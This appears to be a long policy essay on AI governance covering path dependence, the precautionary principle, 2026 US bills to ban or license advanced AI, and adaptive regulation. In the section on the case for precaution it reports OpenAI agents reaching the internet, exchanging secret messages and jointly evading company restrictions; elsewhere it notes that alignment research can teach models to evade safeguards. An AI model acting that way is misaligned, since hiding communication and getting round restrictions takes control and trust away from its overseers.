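Liebowitz and Margolis's *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) found almost no evidence that QWERTY was worse than Dvorak. Their later article in Reason, *Typing Errors* (1996), describes a Navy report in which 14 typists who switched to Dvorak sped up by 75%, while 18 who had extra training on QWERTY sped up by 28%. However, the report measured the Dvorak group from its first test to its last, and the QWERTY group from the average of its first four tests to the average of its last four, which hid much of the QWERTY group's progress. Dvorak owned the patent on his layout and, according to one keyboard expert, conducted the experiment himself.

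Liebowitz and Margolis also doubted that markets often get stuck with the worse product. In another of Arthur's examples, product A is worth 10 to the first buyer and gains 0.1 with each sale, while product B starts at 4 and gains 0.3. Each buyer chooses A, although after 90 sales A is worth 19 and B would have been worth 31 after the same number. According to Puffert's summary, Liebowitz and Margolis replied that B's owner could sell it below cost at first and make a profit later.

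Laboratory results are mixed. Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009) reports an experiment by Hossain and Morgan in which people chose between competing platforms 60 times and never got stuck on the worse one, even when it had a head start. Heggedal and Helland (2012) reproduced this result, but it no longer held after they made seemingly harmless changes to the payoffs.

QWERTY was not a random choice. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) cites an earlier study in which Kay counted how often words in a 145,000-word book by Mark Twain would have used two neighbouring arms of the early machine, a pairing that made jams likely. QWERTY did so 146 times and Dvorak's layout 2,358 times. The keyboard is therefore poor evidence that chance can make a bad standard win and better evidence that a standard can outlive its original purpose, although Galbraith and Kay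 think QWERTY may have survived for other reasons.

Even if Liebowitz and Margolis are right about markets, their remedy works much less well for governments. As Pierson observes, nobody can patent an institution or raise venture capital against its future benefits. A better regulator has no owner to run it at a loss until people adopt it.

### Acting before the facts are in

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the resulting difficulty, known as the *Collingridge dilemma*, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know which changes it needs. By the time its harms are clear, businesses and habits have grown up around it, and change is slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended favoring decisions that people could correct later.

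Caleb Watney gives a recent example from AI research in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*. He recalls that safety researchers once agreed on including alignment research in the text models learn from, so that the models would understand what people wanted. Two or three years later, the emerging view is the opposite, because alignment research can also teach models to evade safeguards. A law requiring companies to include it would have followed the best advice at the time, but might well have made models less safe.

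Influence over policy shrinks less steadily than it does in the urn. Political scientists use the term *critical juncture* for a short period when choices with lasting effects become possible. Pierson's examples include the European party systems, which formed around the conflicts of a few such periods and then stayed much the same for decades. The related term *punctuated equilibrium*, from evolutionary biology, refers to long stretches of little change broken by sudden bursts. Watney, who heads public policy at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, points out that the United States created NASA and the research agency DARPA within a year of the Soviet satellite Sputnik, and wrote most of its modern biosecurity rules soon after the anthrax attacks of 2001. The security laws passed after 9/11 followed the same pattern.

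These bursts give governments further chances to act if they miss the first one. They also leave little time for drafting, which favours proposals that are already prepared. But the theory is harder to apply during a crisis than in hindsight, because historians identify critical junctures by their lasting effects, which officials can only guess at while the crisis is under way.

### Leicht on shaping the terrain

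In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, the policy writer Anton Leicht thinks the next juncture will come in the years he expects between the widespread use of AGI and the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at planning, research and invention. During those years, governments could decide whether anyone may build superintelligence, who should build it and under what safety conditions. They could enforce these decisions because training advanced models takes so much computing power and electricity that it is hard to hide.

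Leicht thinks it is too early to write those rules. Voters do not yet care enough about AI to support drastic measures, and nobody knows enough about superintelligence to design them well. He believes most specific proposals for governing it have already turned out not to apply. Once AGI is in wide use, people will pay attention, but politics may be in a bad state. Office workers in every region could lose their jobs at about the same time, and a country without access to the best AI might attack a rival before falling further behind.

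Leicht therefore recommends improving the political conditions for AI policy before fighting over the rules. Governments and campaigners could start now by softening job losses, spreading access to advanced AI among countries, and helping officials understand the technology. People who disagree with him about superintelligence could still support all of this, because almost any sensible policy will need a government that can debate it calmly.

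Leicht compares the interval to pouring the concrete for a dam, and recalls the 1963 Vajont disaster in Italy, which killed about 2,000 people. The dam held when part of a mountain slid into the reservoir and sent a huge wave over the top, though Leicht calls the disaster a dam collapse. What actually happened suits his argument better, because the dam was strong and the danger came from the ground around it.

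His plan depends on there being an interval, and he accepts that most of the plan would not apply if AI improved itself to superintelligence very quickly. That is a large exception for anyone who thinks, as Tom Davidson does, that an intelligence explosion could easily come soon. It is also hard to set the conditions for later disputes without taking a side in them. For example, deciding which countries get access to advanced AI already means choosing between rival views of national security.

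### MacAskill on choices that never wear off

The philosopher William MacAskill considers a much longer period in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He responds to the objection that the effects of anything people do now will eventually disappear. He focuses on effects that could easily not have happened, would last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's future, and would predictably make that future better or worse.

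Even the most powerful regimes in history have eventually changed or fallen, but MacAskill argues that technology could remove the reasons their rulers lost control. Rulers died, they could not choose the next generation's values, and inventions or foreign rivals upset their plans. A dominant power with AGI could train a system to enforce a constitution and give it control of the police and army. The regime could store copies of the system in several places and occasionally reload the original to check that later versions still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain what the American constitution meant.

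A ruling group would not need all of this at the start. It might begin with only 10 secure years, use them to secure another 20, and use those to secure another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The group's chance of lasting depends heavily on the periods getting longer. If they keep doubling and the group has a 90% chance of surviving each one, it has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of surviving ten periods, which total 10,230 years. If every period lasted only 10 years, it would have about a 4% chance (0.9³¹) of surviving even 310 years.

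The periods might not lengthen, and most of the technologies MacAskill describes do not exist yet. He is not confident that these events will happen, but he thinks they are likely enough to work on. His argument is relevant to a rocky transition because the first step may look reasonable. If AI made biological weapons widely accessible, mass surveillance might save many lives, but it would also help whoever ran it stay in power.

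### The nuclear institutions, 1945 to 1970

Nuclear technology provides a partial test. After 1945, governments had to create institutions for a new and extremely dangerous technology that also had peaceful uses, and enough time has passed to see which of their choices lasted.

| Year | Early choice | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Only the US government may own reactors | Congress let private companies own them from 1954 |
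| 1946 | Nuclear weapons information is secret by default | Still American law |
| 1946 | The United States stops sharing such information with allies | Congress relaxed this for Britain in 1958 |
| 1950s | Power stations adopt the light-water reactor, which the US Navy had developed for submarines | Still the most common design |
| 1954 | One US commission both promotes and regulates nuclear power | Congress abolished it in 1974 and separated the two jobs |
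| 1957 | US law limits what reactor owners must pay after an accident | Congress intended a ten-year measure but has kept renewing it |
| 1957 | An international agency inspects civilian nuclear sites | Still operating |
| 1963 | The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union ban their own tests in the atmosphere | They stopped, but France and China continued until 1974 and 1980 |
| 1968 | A treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states | Still in force, though four other countries now have the bomb |

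Later choices sometimes mattered more than the first ones. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of dangerous atomic activities, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. The more modest International Atomic Energy Agency came 11 years later. Watney points out that it took 18 years after Hiroshima to ban atmospheric tests. The ban and the emergency hotline between Washington and Moscow both followed within a year of the Cuban missile crisis. That timing fits punctuated equilibrium better than it fits the urn model.

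The choices that lasted often had powerful defenders. Under the 1968 treaty, a country counts as a nuclear-weapon state only if it tested a device before 1967, so the five that qualify benefit from keeping that definition. Reactor owners benefit from the limit on their liability. The federal monopoly and the ban on sharing information, which did not last, were opposed by private industry and Britain respectively. Pierson's theory would predict this pattern, but a few cases chosen with hindsight are only modest support for it. Nuclear weapons also require scarce materials and large industrial plants, which made them easier to control than most software.

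### Which AI choices might last

Writers on AI policy make similar claims about legal powers, computing power, the values of AI models and the open release of models. The claim is probably strongest for legal powers. Once a law has created a regulator, the regulator has staff and procedures, companies have paid to comply, and repeal usually takes a new majority. Powers that rest on the support of a single party are less secure. Watney warns that the next administration may gut whatever its predecessor built.

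There is a moderate case that early leaders in computing power will stay ahead. Data centres are expensive to build, and an early centre of an industry tends to attract suppliers and skilled workers, as Silicon Valley did. But AI chips become outdated within a few years, so a leader has to keep buying new ones to stay ahead. Puffert considers durable equipment the most trivial source of path dependence, because its effect ends when the equipment wears out. MacAskill thinks that a small lead could become decisive during an intelligence explosion. If he is right, today's distribution of chips matters enormously, but his view depends on a forecast of how fast AI will advance, which cannot be established from the history of older industries.

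At present, developers can fairly easily change the values they give their models. Companies replace their models often, and researchers reversed their advice on training data within about three years. The case that early choices shape what comes later would become much stronger if governments gave AI systems lasting authority over laws or armies, as in MacAskill's example.

Open release differs from the others because nobody can undo it. Once a company publishes a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, other people can keep copies forever. The effects may still fade, as when an ordinary chatbot stops mattering because better ones have appeared. But a model that could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus would remain a threat until there were good defences against that virus.

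### When the early choice is wrong

A government that can make its good choices last can also lock in bad ones. In *The Future and Its Friends*, Dean Ball (2025) argues that institutions rest on unstated assumptions about what is easy and hard, and that technology keeps changing both. He compares modern science, with its separate experiments, papers and grants, to a bakery that tries to make 1,000 cakes a day by building 1,000 home kitchens. A factory would work far better, but someone standing in a kitchen would have trouble imagining one. Ball worries most that people who resist change will preserve today's institutions "in amber". Rules written before anyone knows what AI will make easy could have that effect. Watney, who wants much more preparation, concedes that some of the nuclear institutions went too far and made nuclear power almost impossible to build for a generation.

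Waiting does not avoid the problem entirely. American officials who controlled wages during the Second World War were not trying to design a health system, but employers built one around the wage controls. If legislators leave AI alone, companies and courts will set many of the initial conditions instead, and people will organise their lives around those too.

Governments can reduce the danger by writing fewer specifics into law. A duty to report serious accidents relies on fewer guesses about the technology than a rule about what text a model may learn from, so it is less likely to become harmful as AI changes. Legislators can also give a law an expiry date, although this may achieve less than they hope. In 1957, Congress set an expiry date when it limited the liability of nuclear reactor owners, but the limit is still in force.

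## The precautionary view: restrict until safety is shown

Some people argue that if nobody can count on correcting early mistakes with AI, governments should restrict it until someone has shown that it is safe. They rely on the *precautionary principle*, a family of rules that justify protecting against a serious possible harm before anyone has proved it. Marchant and Stevens would reserve such rules for dangers like engineered viruses, but in 2026 several members of the US Congress proposed applying them to AI.

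### From German clean-air law to Wingspread

The precautionary principle comes from West German environmental law of the 1970s, where lawyers called it the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, roughly the principle of taking care in advance. A 1974 clean-air law told factory owners to limit pollution as far as the available technology allowed, even if nobody could trace a specific harm to their factory. In 1983, while scientists still disagreed about why German forests looked sick, the government made large power stations remove most of the sulphur from their smoke. Most of the forests survived, but people still disagree about whether the rule saved them or scientists had exaggerated the danger. This kind of uncertainty often makes precaution hard to judge afterwards.

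The idea spread through agreements on North Sea pollution in the 1980s. In 1992, governments meeting in Rio de Janeiro adopted the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, whose Principle 15 set out a precautionary approach at the global level for the first time, according to GDRC's *The Rio Declaration*. In 1998 a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed on a much stricter version, SEHN's *Wingspread Statement*. (SEHN is the Science and Environmental Health Network, which organised the meeting.)

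### Three versions of the principle

The Rio version requires only that, where damage could be serious or irreversible, governments not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". A government that accepts this may still reject a particular measure as not cost-effective. *Radical Optionality* (2026), by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, describes a similar version used by the European Union, which weighs the downsides of regulating against the downsides of failing to regulate. Winter and Bullock are critics of the stricter versions.

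Under the Wingspread version, whoever proposes an activity "should bear the burden of proof". American law already treats medicines this way, since a company must show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. The statement also calls for an open, democratic process that examines every alternative, including doing nothing.

A third version applies only to catastrophic or irreversible harm and has no single official text. In Winter and Bullock's summary, even a very low probability of an "infinite" cost, such as human extinction, outweighs a high probability of a large but finite benefit.

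| Version | Who has to make the case | What it could mean for a new AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty is no excuse | The government, but without needing full proof of harm | The developer must test the model and report accidents |
| The proponent must prove safety | The developer | Nobody may release the model until a regulator accepts the evidence |
| Catastrophic harm | The developer, once ruin is a realistic possibility | Nobody may build the model if it could cause ruin, while ordinary rules cover the rest |

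### The case for applying it to AI

Supporters of precaution worry most that a mistake with superintelligence would be permanent. People might be unable to shut down a system that could outplan and resist them. The encyclopaedia article *Superintelligence ban* reports their view that even limited experiments with such systems could have irreversible results, including the loss of human control over decisions. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely, as well as strong public support. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed it.

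People can hold this view without expecting a bad outcome. Fortune's *"It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down'"* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong" and concludes that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

A second concern is that developers cannot reliably tell whether their systems are safe. Senator Bernie Sanders says the leaders of the major AI companies admit "that they do not fully understand the technology". *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from his Senate office, describes an incident that became public in July 2026. More than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI found their own way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly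 two weeks to notice. The incident is good evidence that a leading developer can lose track of its own systems, but weaker evidence of irreversibility, since OpenAI eventually noticed.

Supporters also doubt that companies or Congress will correct mistakes later. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff 2026), Senator Adam Schiff of California recalls leaving social media companies to regulate themselves and writes, "We failed on social media (and still are)." Sanders's office points out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop or delay development if their models outgrew their safeguards, and says none has taken meaningful steps to back up that promise. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other campaign groups argued that voluntary transparency goes only as far as the companies allow, and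 asked for mandatory, independent audits (ARI 2026).

These arguments for waiting are strongest for systems that could copy themselves, resist shutdown or help somebody make a weapon, because later correction might be impossible. They are much less convincing for a badly behaved chatbot, which a company can withdraw even if Congress acts slowly, as it has on social media.

### The proposals of 2026

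Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban any system that exceeds human performance across most kinds of intellectual work, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also immediately pause work on other advanced systems. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that "advanced" means trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twice that. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

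The permanent ban follows the catastrophic version of the precautionary principle, while the pause and the charters follow the Wingspread version. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar compare this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

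One clause could make the bill much broader than its title suggests. As Del Schlangen explains in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill also forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence. The first is the ability to automate AI research or greatly speed it up. The sponsors said in their press release that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI". By that description, the bill would outlaw models already in use. The evaluation group METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was being used in research. Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" aimed only at *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI repeatedly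 designs better AI.

Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December 2026 (the date on the press release carried by Targeted News Service), takes a narrower approach. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call it a full licensing regime for advanced models, because developers would need approval before releasing one. Independent organisations would test the models, and a new regulator in the Commerce Department could block dangerous ones. Development could continue in the meantime. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law.

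Checking models before release also has support outside the campaign for a ban. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centrist think tank Third Way, defends it by pointing to the long American history of regulating products that affect health and safety before they go on sale. However, a check at release would miss harm that happens earlier, as when OpenAI's agents got onto the internet. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would therefore place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use as well.

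| Proposal | What would have to wait | Until | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act | Building new data centres | Congress passes safeguards against AI's dangers | Introduced in March |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Work on advanced AI | A new department is staffed and has set rules | Introduced in September |
| SAFE AI Act | Internal use and release of advanced models | Models meet government safety standards | Discussion draft |
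| MONITOR Act | Release of advanced models | The regulator approves | Introduced on 3 December |

None of these is law. The oldest, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), went to the Commerce Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. Bills that have not passed lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control the next Congress, which should help, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Before the elections, Fortune considered the superintelligence ban unlikely to pass, while the SAFE draft already has a Republican backer.

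### Sunstein's objection

Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, made the best-known criticism of the strict version in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that a rule against any action not shown to be safe forbids every option, including the regulation it is supposed to justify. If a country bans nuclear power because of a possible accident, it may burn more coal, which also kills people. If it bans genetically modified crops, some people may go hungry.

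Sunstein thought people miss this because they notice some risks and overlook others. They fear losing what they have more than they regret missing a gain, and they worry about dangers that come easily to mind. It is easy to picture a rogue AI system escaping after reading about one, and much harder to picture a patient who dies in 2035 because a pause delayed the research that would have produced a treatment.

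The objection applies to a literal reading of the Wingspread version, because pausing AI could also cause harm and nobody can prove in advance that a pause is safe. It does not apply to the Rio version, which asks only for cost-effective measures.

### Three replies

**Consistency and proportionality.** The philosopher Daniel Steel answered Sunstein in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He argues that a precautionary rule must state what kind of harm triggers it and how much evidence of that harm is needed. The rule may then recommend a measure only if it does not also forbid that measure, a requirement Steel calls *consistency*. Among the measures that pass, a government should choose the one with the lowest cost and fewest side effects. He treats both requirements as parts of *proportionality*, which means matching the response to how plausible and how severe the threat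 is.

For example, the rule "prevent any catastrophe that could come about by a scientifically plausible mechanism" might recommend banning superintelligence. The ban would slow medical progress, which would be a serious harm but probably not a catastrophe of the same kind, so the rule would not forbid the ban on that ground. A hostile government building superintelligence first could be such a catastrophe. If a ban by one country could plausibly lead to that, it fails Steel's test, although an enforceable international ban might pass. Steel's reply therefore keeps the principle from forbidding every option, but it does not settle whether the United States should act alone.

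*Maximin* is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose racing ahead with AI is worth 100 if the technology proves safe and −1,000 if it does not, while pausing is worth 60 in the first case and −10 in the second. Under maximin, pausing is the better choice because its worst outcome is −10 rather than −1,000. Someone who compared expected values instead would race ahead if the chance of the technology proving unsafe were below about 3.9%.

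Maximin would be absurd as a rule for every decision, because people who followed it would usually stay at home rather than risk being killed crossing a road. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) that it is reasonable under three conditions, which he took from John Rawls: decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options have unacceptable worst outcomes. He added that the outcomes considered must be realistic. Sunstein later accepted a precautionary principle for catastrophes under similar restrictions.

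AI fits the first condition fairly well, since experts disagree widely about the chance of disaster. The second is harder to meet because, while a healthy person in a rich country might be content with today's living standards, someone with an incurable disease has a great deal to gain from faster research. The result also depends on listing the right worst cases. If a pause let a hostile power win, and that outcome were worth −1,200, racing ahead would be the maximin choice.

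In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Nassim Taleb and four co-authors defend precaution mathematically. They distinguish local harm, from which the rest of the world can recover, from *ruin*, which spreads and can destroy the whole system. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails for ruin because nobody survives to benefit from the next gamble. If each gamble carries a chance *p* of ruin, the chance of surviving *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 1% each, the chance of surviving 100 gambles is about 37%.

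Taleb and his co-authors use the principle sparingly. They apply it to genetically modified crops, which can spread, but not to nuclear power stations, whose accidents they consider local. By the same reasoning, a program that reads X-rays would need no special precaution, while a system that could copy itself across the internet might. But the formula assumes that the risk stays the same with each attempt, and engineers may learn from earlier ones. It also largely leaves out other risks of ruin that a society would face if it stopped taking this one.

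### Foreign developers and lost benefits

Winter and Bullock accept that the catastrophic argument is sound in theory but doubt that it supports restricting AI. Their first reason is that AI research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states, so restrictions in liberal democracies might not make a catastrophe less likely.

Many supporters of restriction agree that restrictions in one country are not enough. MIRI, a research institute that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, says so in its publication *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*. The Sanders–Casar bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to keep others from building superintelligence. Some developers also say they would slow down if their rivals did. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office,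 cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both said this in early 2026. In July, according to Whitesides's House office, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development.

These replies show support for an agreement, but none exists, and the bill would start its pause at once without waiting for one. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, often a harsh critic of AI companies, opposes the bill partly for this reason. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) rejects a permanent, unilateral ban but would consider a temporary pause, perhaps lasting years. He also wants an AI agency.

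Winter and Bullock's other main objection is that AI's benefits may be as "infinite" as its risks. A powerful system could prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, and a richer society might invest more in avoiding catastrophes. They add that new technologies have usually, though not always, helped society in the long term. Supporters of precaution can answer that people can only compile such a record for technologies they survived. They can also say that a temporary pause delays most benefits without destroying them, although people who die during the pause would miss those benefits. This second answer does not apply to the permanent half of the Sanders–Casar bill.

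Whether delaying superintelligence improves the chance of survival depends on what the delay achieves. Suppose, for illustration, that the world faces a 0.1% chance of ruin each year from causes other than AI. Building superintelligence carries a one-off 5% chance of ruin, but if all goes well it cuts the yearly risk to 0.01%. Over any period longer than about 57 years, building it now gives a better chance of survival than a permanent ban. A ten-year pause would be better still if safety research in that time brought the one-off risk below about 4.1%. If the research achieved nothing, the pause would only add ten years of the higher background risk.

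Winter and Bullock also thought in April 2026 that sweeping measures, such as a treaty against frontier AI development, had no realistic chance of becoming law soon. They are probably still right about a treaty. But by December, Congress had before it three serious bills that would let the government block dangerous models, which suggests that what is politically possible can change quickly.

### Where precaution and preparation part

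People who favor precaution and people who favor preparing for a rocky transition agree that governments should act before anyone has proved the danger. Someone who accepts only the Rio version of the precautionary principle could also support preparation, because extra judges or better unemployment insurance may well be cost-effective measures against an uncertain harm.

The stricter versions of the precautionary principle differ from preparation in who bears the burden of proof. Under the Wingspread Statement, the developer must show that a model is safe. A government preparing for disruption doesn't require this proof from developers, but it has to show that its own measures are worth their cost. Precaution also delays development or release, whereas people can prepare while both continue.

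The arguments for restriction and for preparation also treat a good expected outcome differently. A developer who is 95% confident of success has not met the Wingspread standard, and a supporter of the catastrophic version of the precautionary principle may consider the remaining 5% decisive. Someone who thinks the danger is far smaller has little reason to want a ban but, as in the earlier break-even example, almost as much reason to prepare.

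A safety test would also approve many of the systems that could cause a disruptive transition. The AI lawyers in Hammond's example could pass it and still overwhelm the courts. A regulator could refuse to license them until the courts were ready, but the decision would then depend on the courts' readiness rather than the systems' safety.

A pause could give governments time to prepare institutions, but officials would still have to do the work. Ending the Sanders–Casar pause depends on one kind of preparation, a working department with rules. The sponsors' summary assigns that department to find and remove dangerous capabilities, but does not mention displaced workers or overloaded courts. Under this condition, Congress could also prolong the pause indefinitely by refusing to fund the department's staff, while companies would have a reason to press for a department that opened quickly and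 checked little.

Safety rules need people to carry them out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body, would evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluators missed their deadline, so the rule would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to finish evaluations on time. Agreeing on definitions also takes time. Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, the definition of an incident serious enough to report was still unsettled.

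Unless the precursor clause removed today's leading models, businesses could keep adopting them during a pause, which would still cause some of the disruption. Companies might also keep buying chips, allowing them to train much larger models as soon as the pause ended. A government would be better prepared at the end of a two-year pause if it used the time to hire examiners, rehearse its response to a surge in unemployment and modernise its courts. If it lost that time to disputes over the new department's budget, it could face the same disruption two years later, perhaps at a faster pace.

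## The adaptive view: act, monitor and revise

Other people would let AI development continue under modest rules and change the rules as evidence comes in. This is *adaptive governance*, rule-making that builds in monitoring and revision. Its supporters expect officials to make some mistakes about AI, so they want those mistakes to be quick to find and easy to correct. People have tried the approach for about fifty years on forests, rivers, air pollution and flood defence, nearly all of which change far more slowly than AI.

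### From forests to regulation

The Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling set out *adaptive management* in *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (1978). One of his cases was the spruce budworm, a caterpillar that periodically strips the forests of eastern Canada. New Brunswick sprayed insecticide for decades, which kept the trees alive and the paper mills supplied. But spraying also preserved large areas of mature forest, the budworm's best food, so stopping risked a worse outbreak. Holling thought that managers who do not fully understand a system should treat each policy as an experiment. They should predict what it will do, measure what happens, and change the policy when the prediction fails.

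The US government tried this at Glen Canyon Dam on the Colorado River. In 1996 it released a week-long artificial flood to rebuild sandbars in the Grand Canyon. Many of the new bars soon washed away, and researchers learned that the river had much less spare sand than they had believed. The government took eight years to act on this finding, releasing the next such flood in 2004, just after a tributary had delivered fresh sand. Many programmes never run a large experiment. Carl Walters, who had worked with Holling, reported in 1997 that only seven of the 25 river and coastal planning exercises he had joined led to one.

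Dietz, Ostrom and Stern (2003), in *The Struggle to Govern the Commons*, applied similar ideas to institutions. They observed that stable communities have looked after shared fisheries and pastures for centuries, but that their arrangements often fail when change is rapid. Governing a shared resource is easier where people can monitor it cheaply, change is moderate, users know one another, and the community can keep outsiders away. AI meets hardly any of these conditions. For harder cases, they recommend overlapping layers of institutions, so that one can catch problems that another misses, and rules that allow experimentation.

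*Planned adaptation* is a stricter idea. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) define it in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* as requiring a regulator both to revise its rules when knowledge improves and to take steps to produce that knowledge. They found few American programmes that did both. One was the Environmental Protection Agency's work on fine airborne particles. The agency set its first limits in 1997, during a fierce dispute over the health studies behind them. Congress paid for years of further research, an independent institute reanalysed the original data and largely confirmed the findings, and in 2006 the agency nearly halved the daily limit.

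Medicines are a less encouraging example. Oye's slides *Lessons of the Past* (2016) describe *adaptive licensing*, in which a regulator approves a drug early for the patients most likely to benefit, follows them through registries and health records, and then adjusts the licence. American regulators already had something similar. In 2011 they approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, on condition that its maker completed another trial. The trial found no benefit in 2019. Regulators had the power to revise their decision and the evidence to justify it, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. By then it had patients, prescribers and a manufacturer willing to fight for it, as Pierson's account of path dependence would predict.

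### Policy pathways in the Netherlands

Institutions can promise to review a policy without deciding what they will do if it has stopped working. In 2013, Marjolijn Haasnoot and three colleagues proposed a method for this problem called *dynamic adaptive policy pathways*. The Netherlands uses a version of it in its Delta Programme, the national plan for flood safety and fresh water. Nobody knows how far the sea will rise by 2100, and large flood defences take many years to build, so waiting for certainty would be expensive, and so would building for the worst case at once. The method works roughly as follows.

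1. *Set an objective that holds under every forecast.* By 2050, people living behind Dutch flood defences should face a yearly chance of dying in a flood of no more than 1 in 100,000. The target is the same whether the sea rises by 30 centimetres or a metre.

2. *Find each measure's tipping point*, the conditions under which it no longer meets the objective. Engineers designed the Maeslant barrier, a pair of enormous gates that protects Rotterdam from storm surges, for about 50 centimetres of sea-level rise. A faster rise brings the date forward but leaves the tipping point where it was.

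3. *Map what could come next.* Planners list the measures that could follow, such as higher dikes or a new barrier, and note which choices would rule others out. The result looks like a metro map. Each policy is a line, its tipping point is the last stop, and passengers can change lines only at certain stations.

4. *Choose signposts.* These are measurements that give early warning of a tipping point, such as sea level, river flow and the loss of Antarctic ice. A group of experts watches them and advises the programme.

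5. *Prepare the switches.* Keeping land beside a dike free of buildings makes it possible to widen the dike later. In 2008 a government committee recommended raising the IJsselmeer, the country's largest lake, by up to 1.5 metres. The government decided in 2014 to hold the average winter level until 2050, using pumps, and to keep a smaller rise available for later.

6. *Review on a fixed schedule.* The programme reports to parliament every year and reconsiders its main decisions every six.

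A switch has to begin well before the tipping point, because the next measure takes time to build. Suppose replacing the barrier takes 20 years. If the sea rises 3 millimetres a year, it will rise 6 centimetres during construction, so work must start by the time the rise reaches 44 centimetres. At 10 millimetres a year, work must start by 30 centimetres.

The Delta Programme is good evidence that a government can keep such a procedure running through several changes of coalition. It has its own fund and commissioner, and the public remembers the flood of 1953, which killed more than 1,800 people. It is weaker evidence that the switches would work under pressure, because the government has not yet had to make the largest ones.

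### How fixed rules age

The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 included no such plan. Record companies feared that people would make perfect digital copies of music, so Congress required digital audio recorders to block copies of copies and made manufacturers pay a royalty on each machine. The law didn't cover ordinary computers, which people soon used to copy music instead. In June 1999, the month the file-sharing service Napster opened, a federal appeals court ruled that the Rio, an early portable MP3 player, fell outside the Act because it copied files from a computer's hard drive.

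California's SB 1047 could have become outdated much faster. The bill, which the state legislature passed in August 2024, would have imposed safety duties on developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing threshold, but the cost threshold would have moved only with inflation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, partly because smaller models might turn out to be just as dangerous. In December the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which rivalled leading American models on many tests, and put the cost of its final training run at about $5.6 million. That figure leaves out earlier research and failed experiments, but even several times as much would have been far below $100 million. V3 was not a catastrophic danger, but cost had stopped being a good guide to capability within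 four months of the vote.

California's next attempt was more adaptive. A group of experts that Newsom convened after the veto recommended in June 2025 that legislators be ready to change both the metric a threshold uses and its numerical value. SB 53, which he signed that September, requires a state department to review the law's definition of a frontier model every year. The department can only recommend changes, which take effect only if the legislature passes them.

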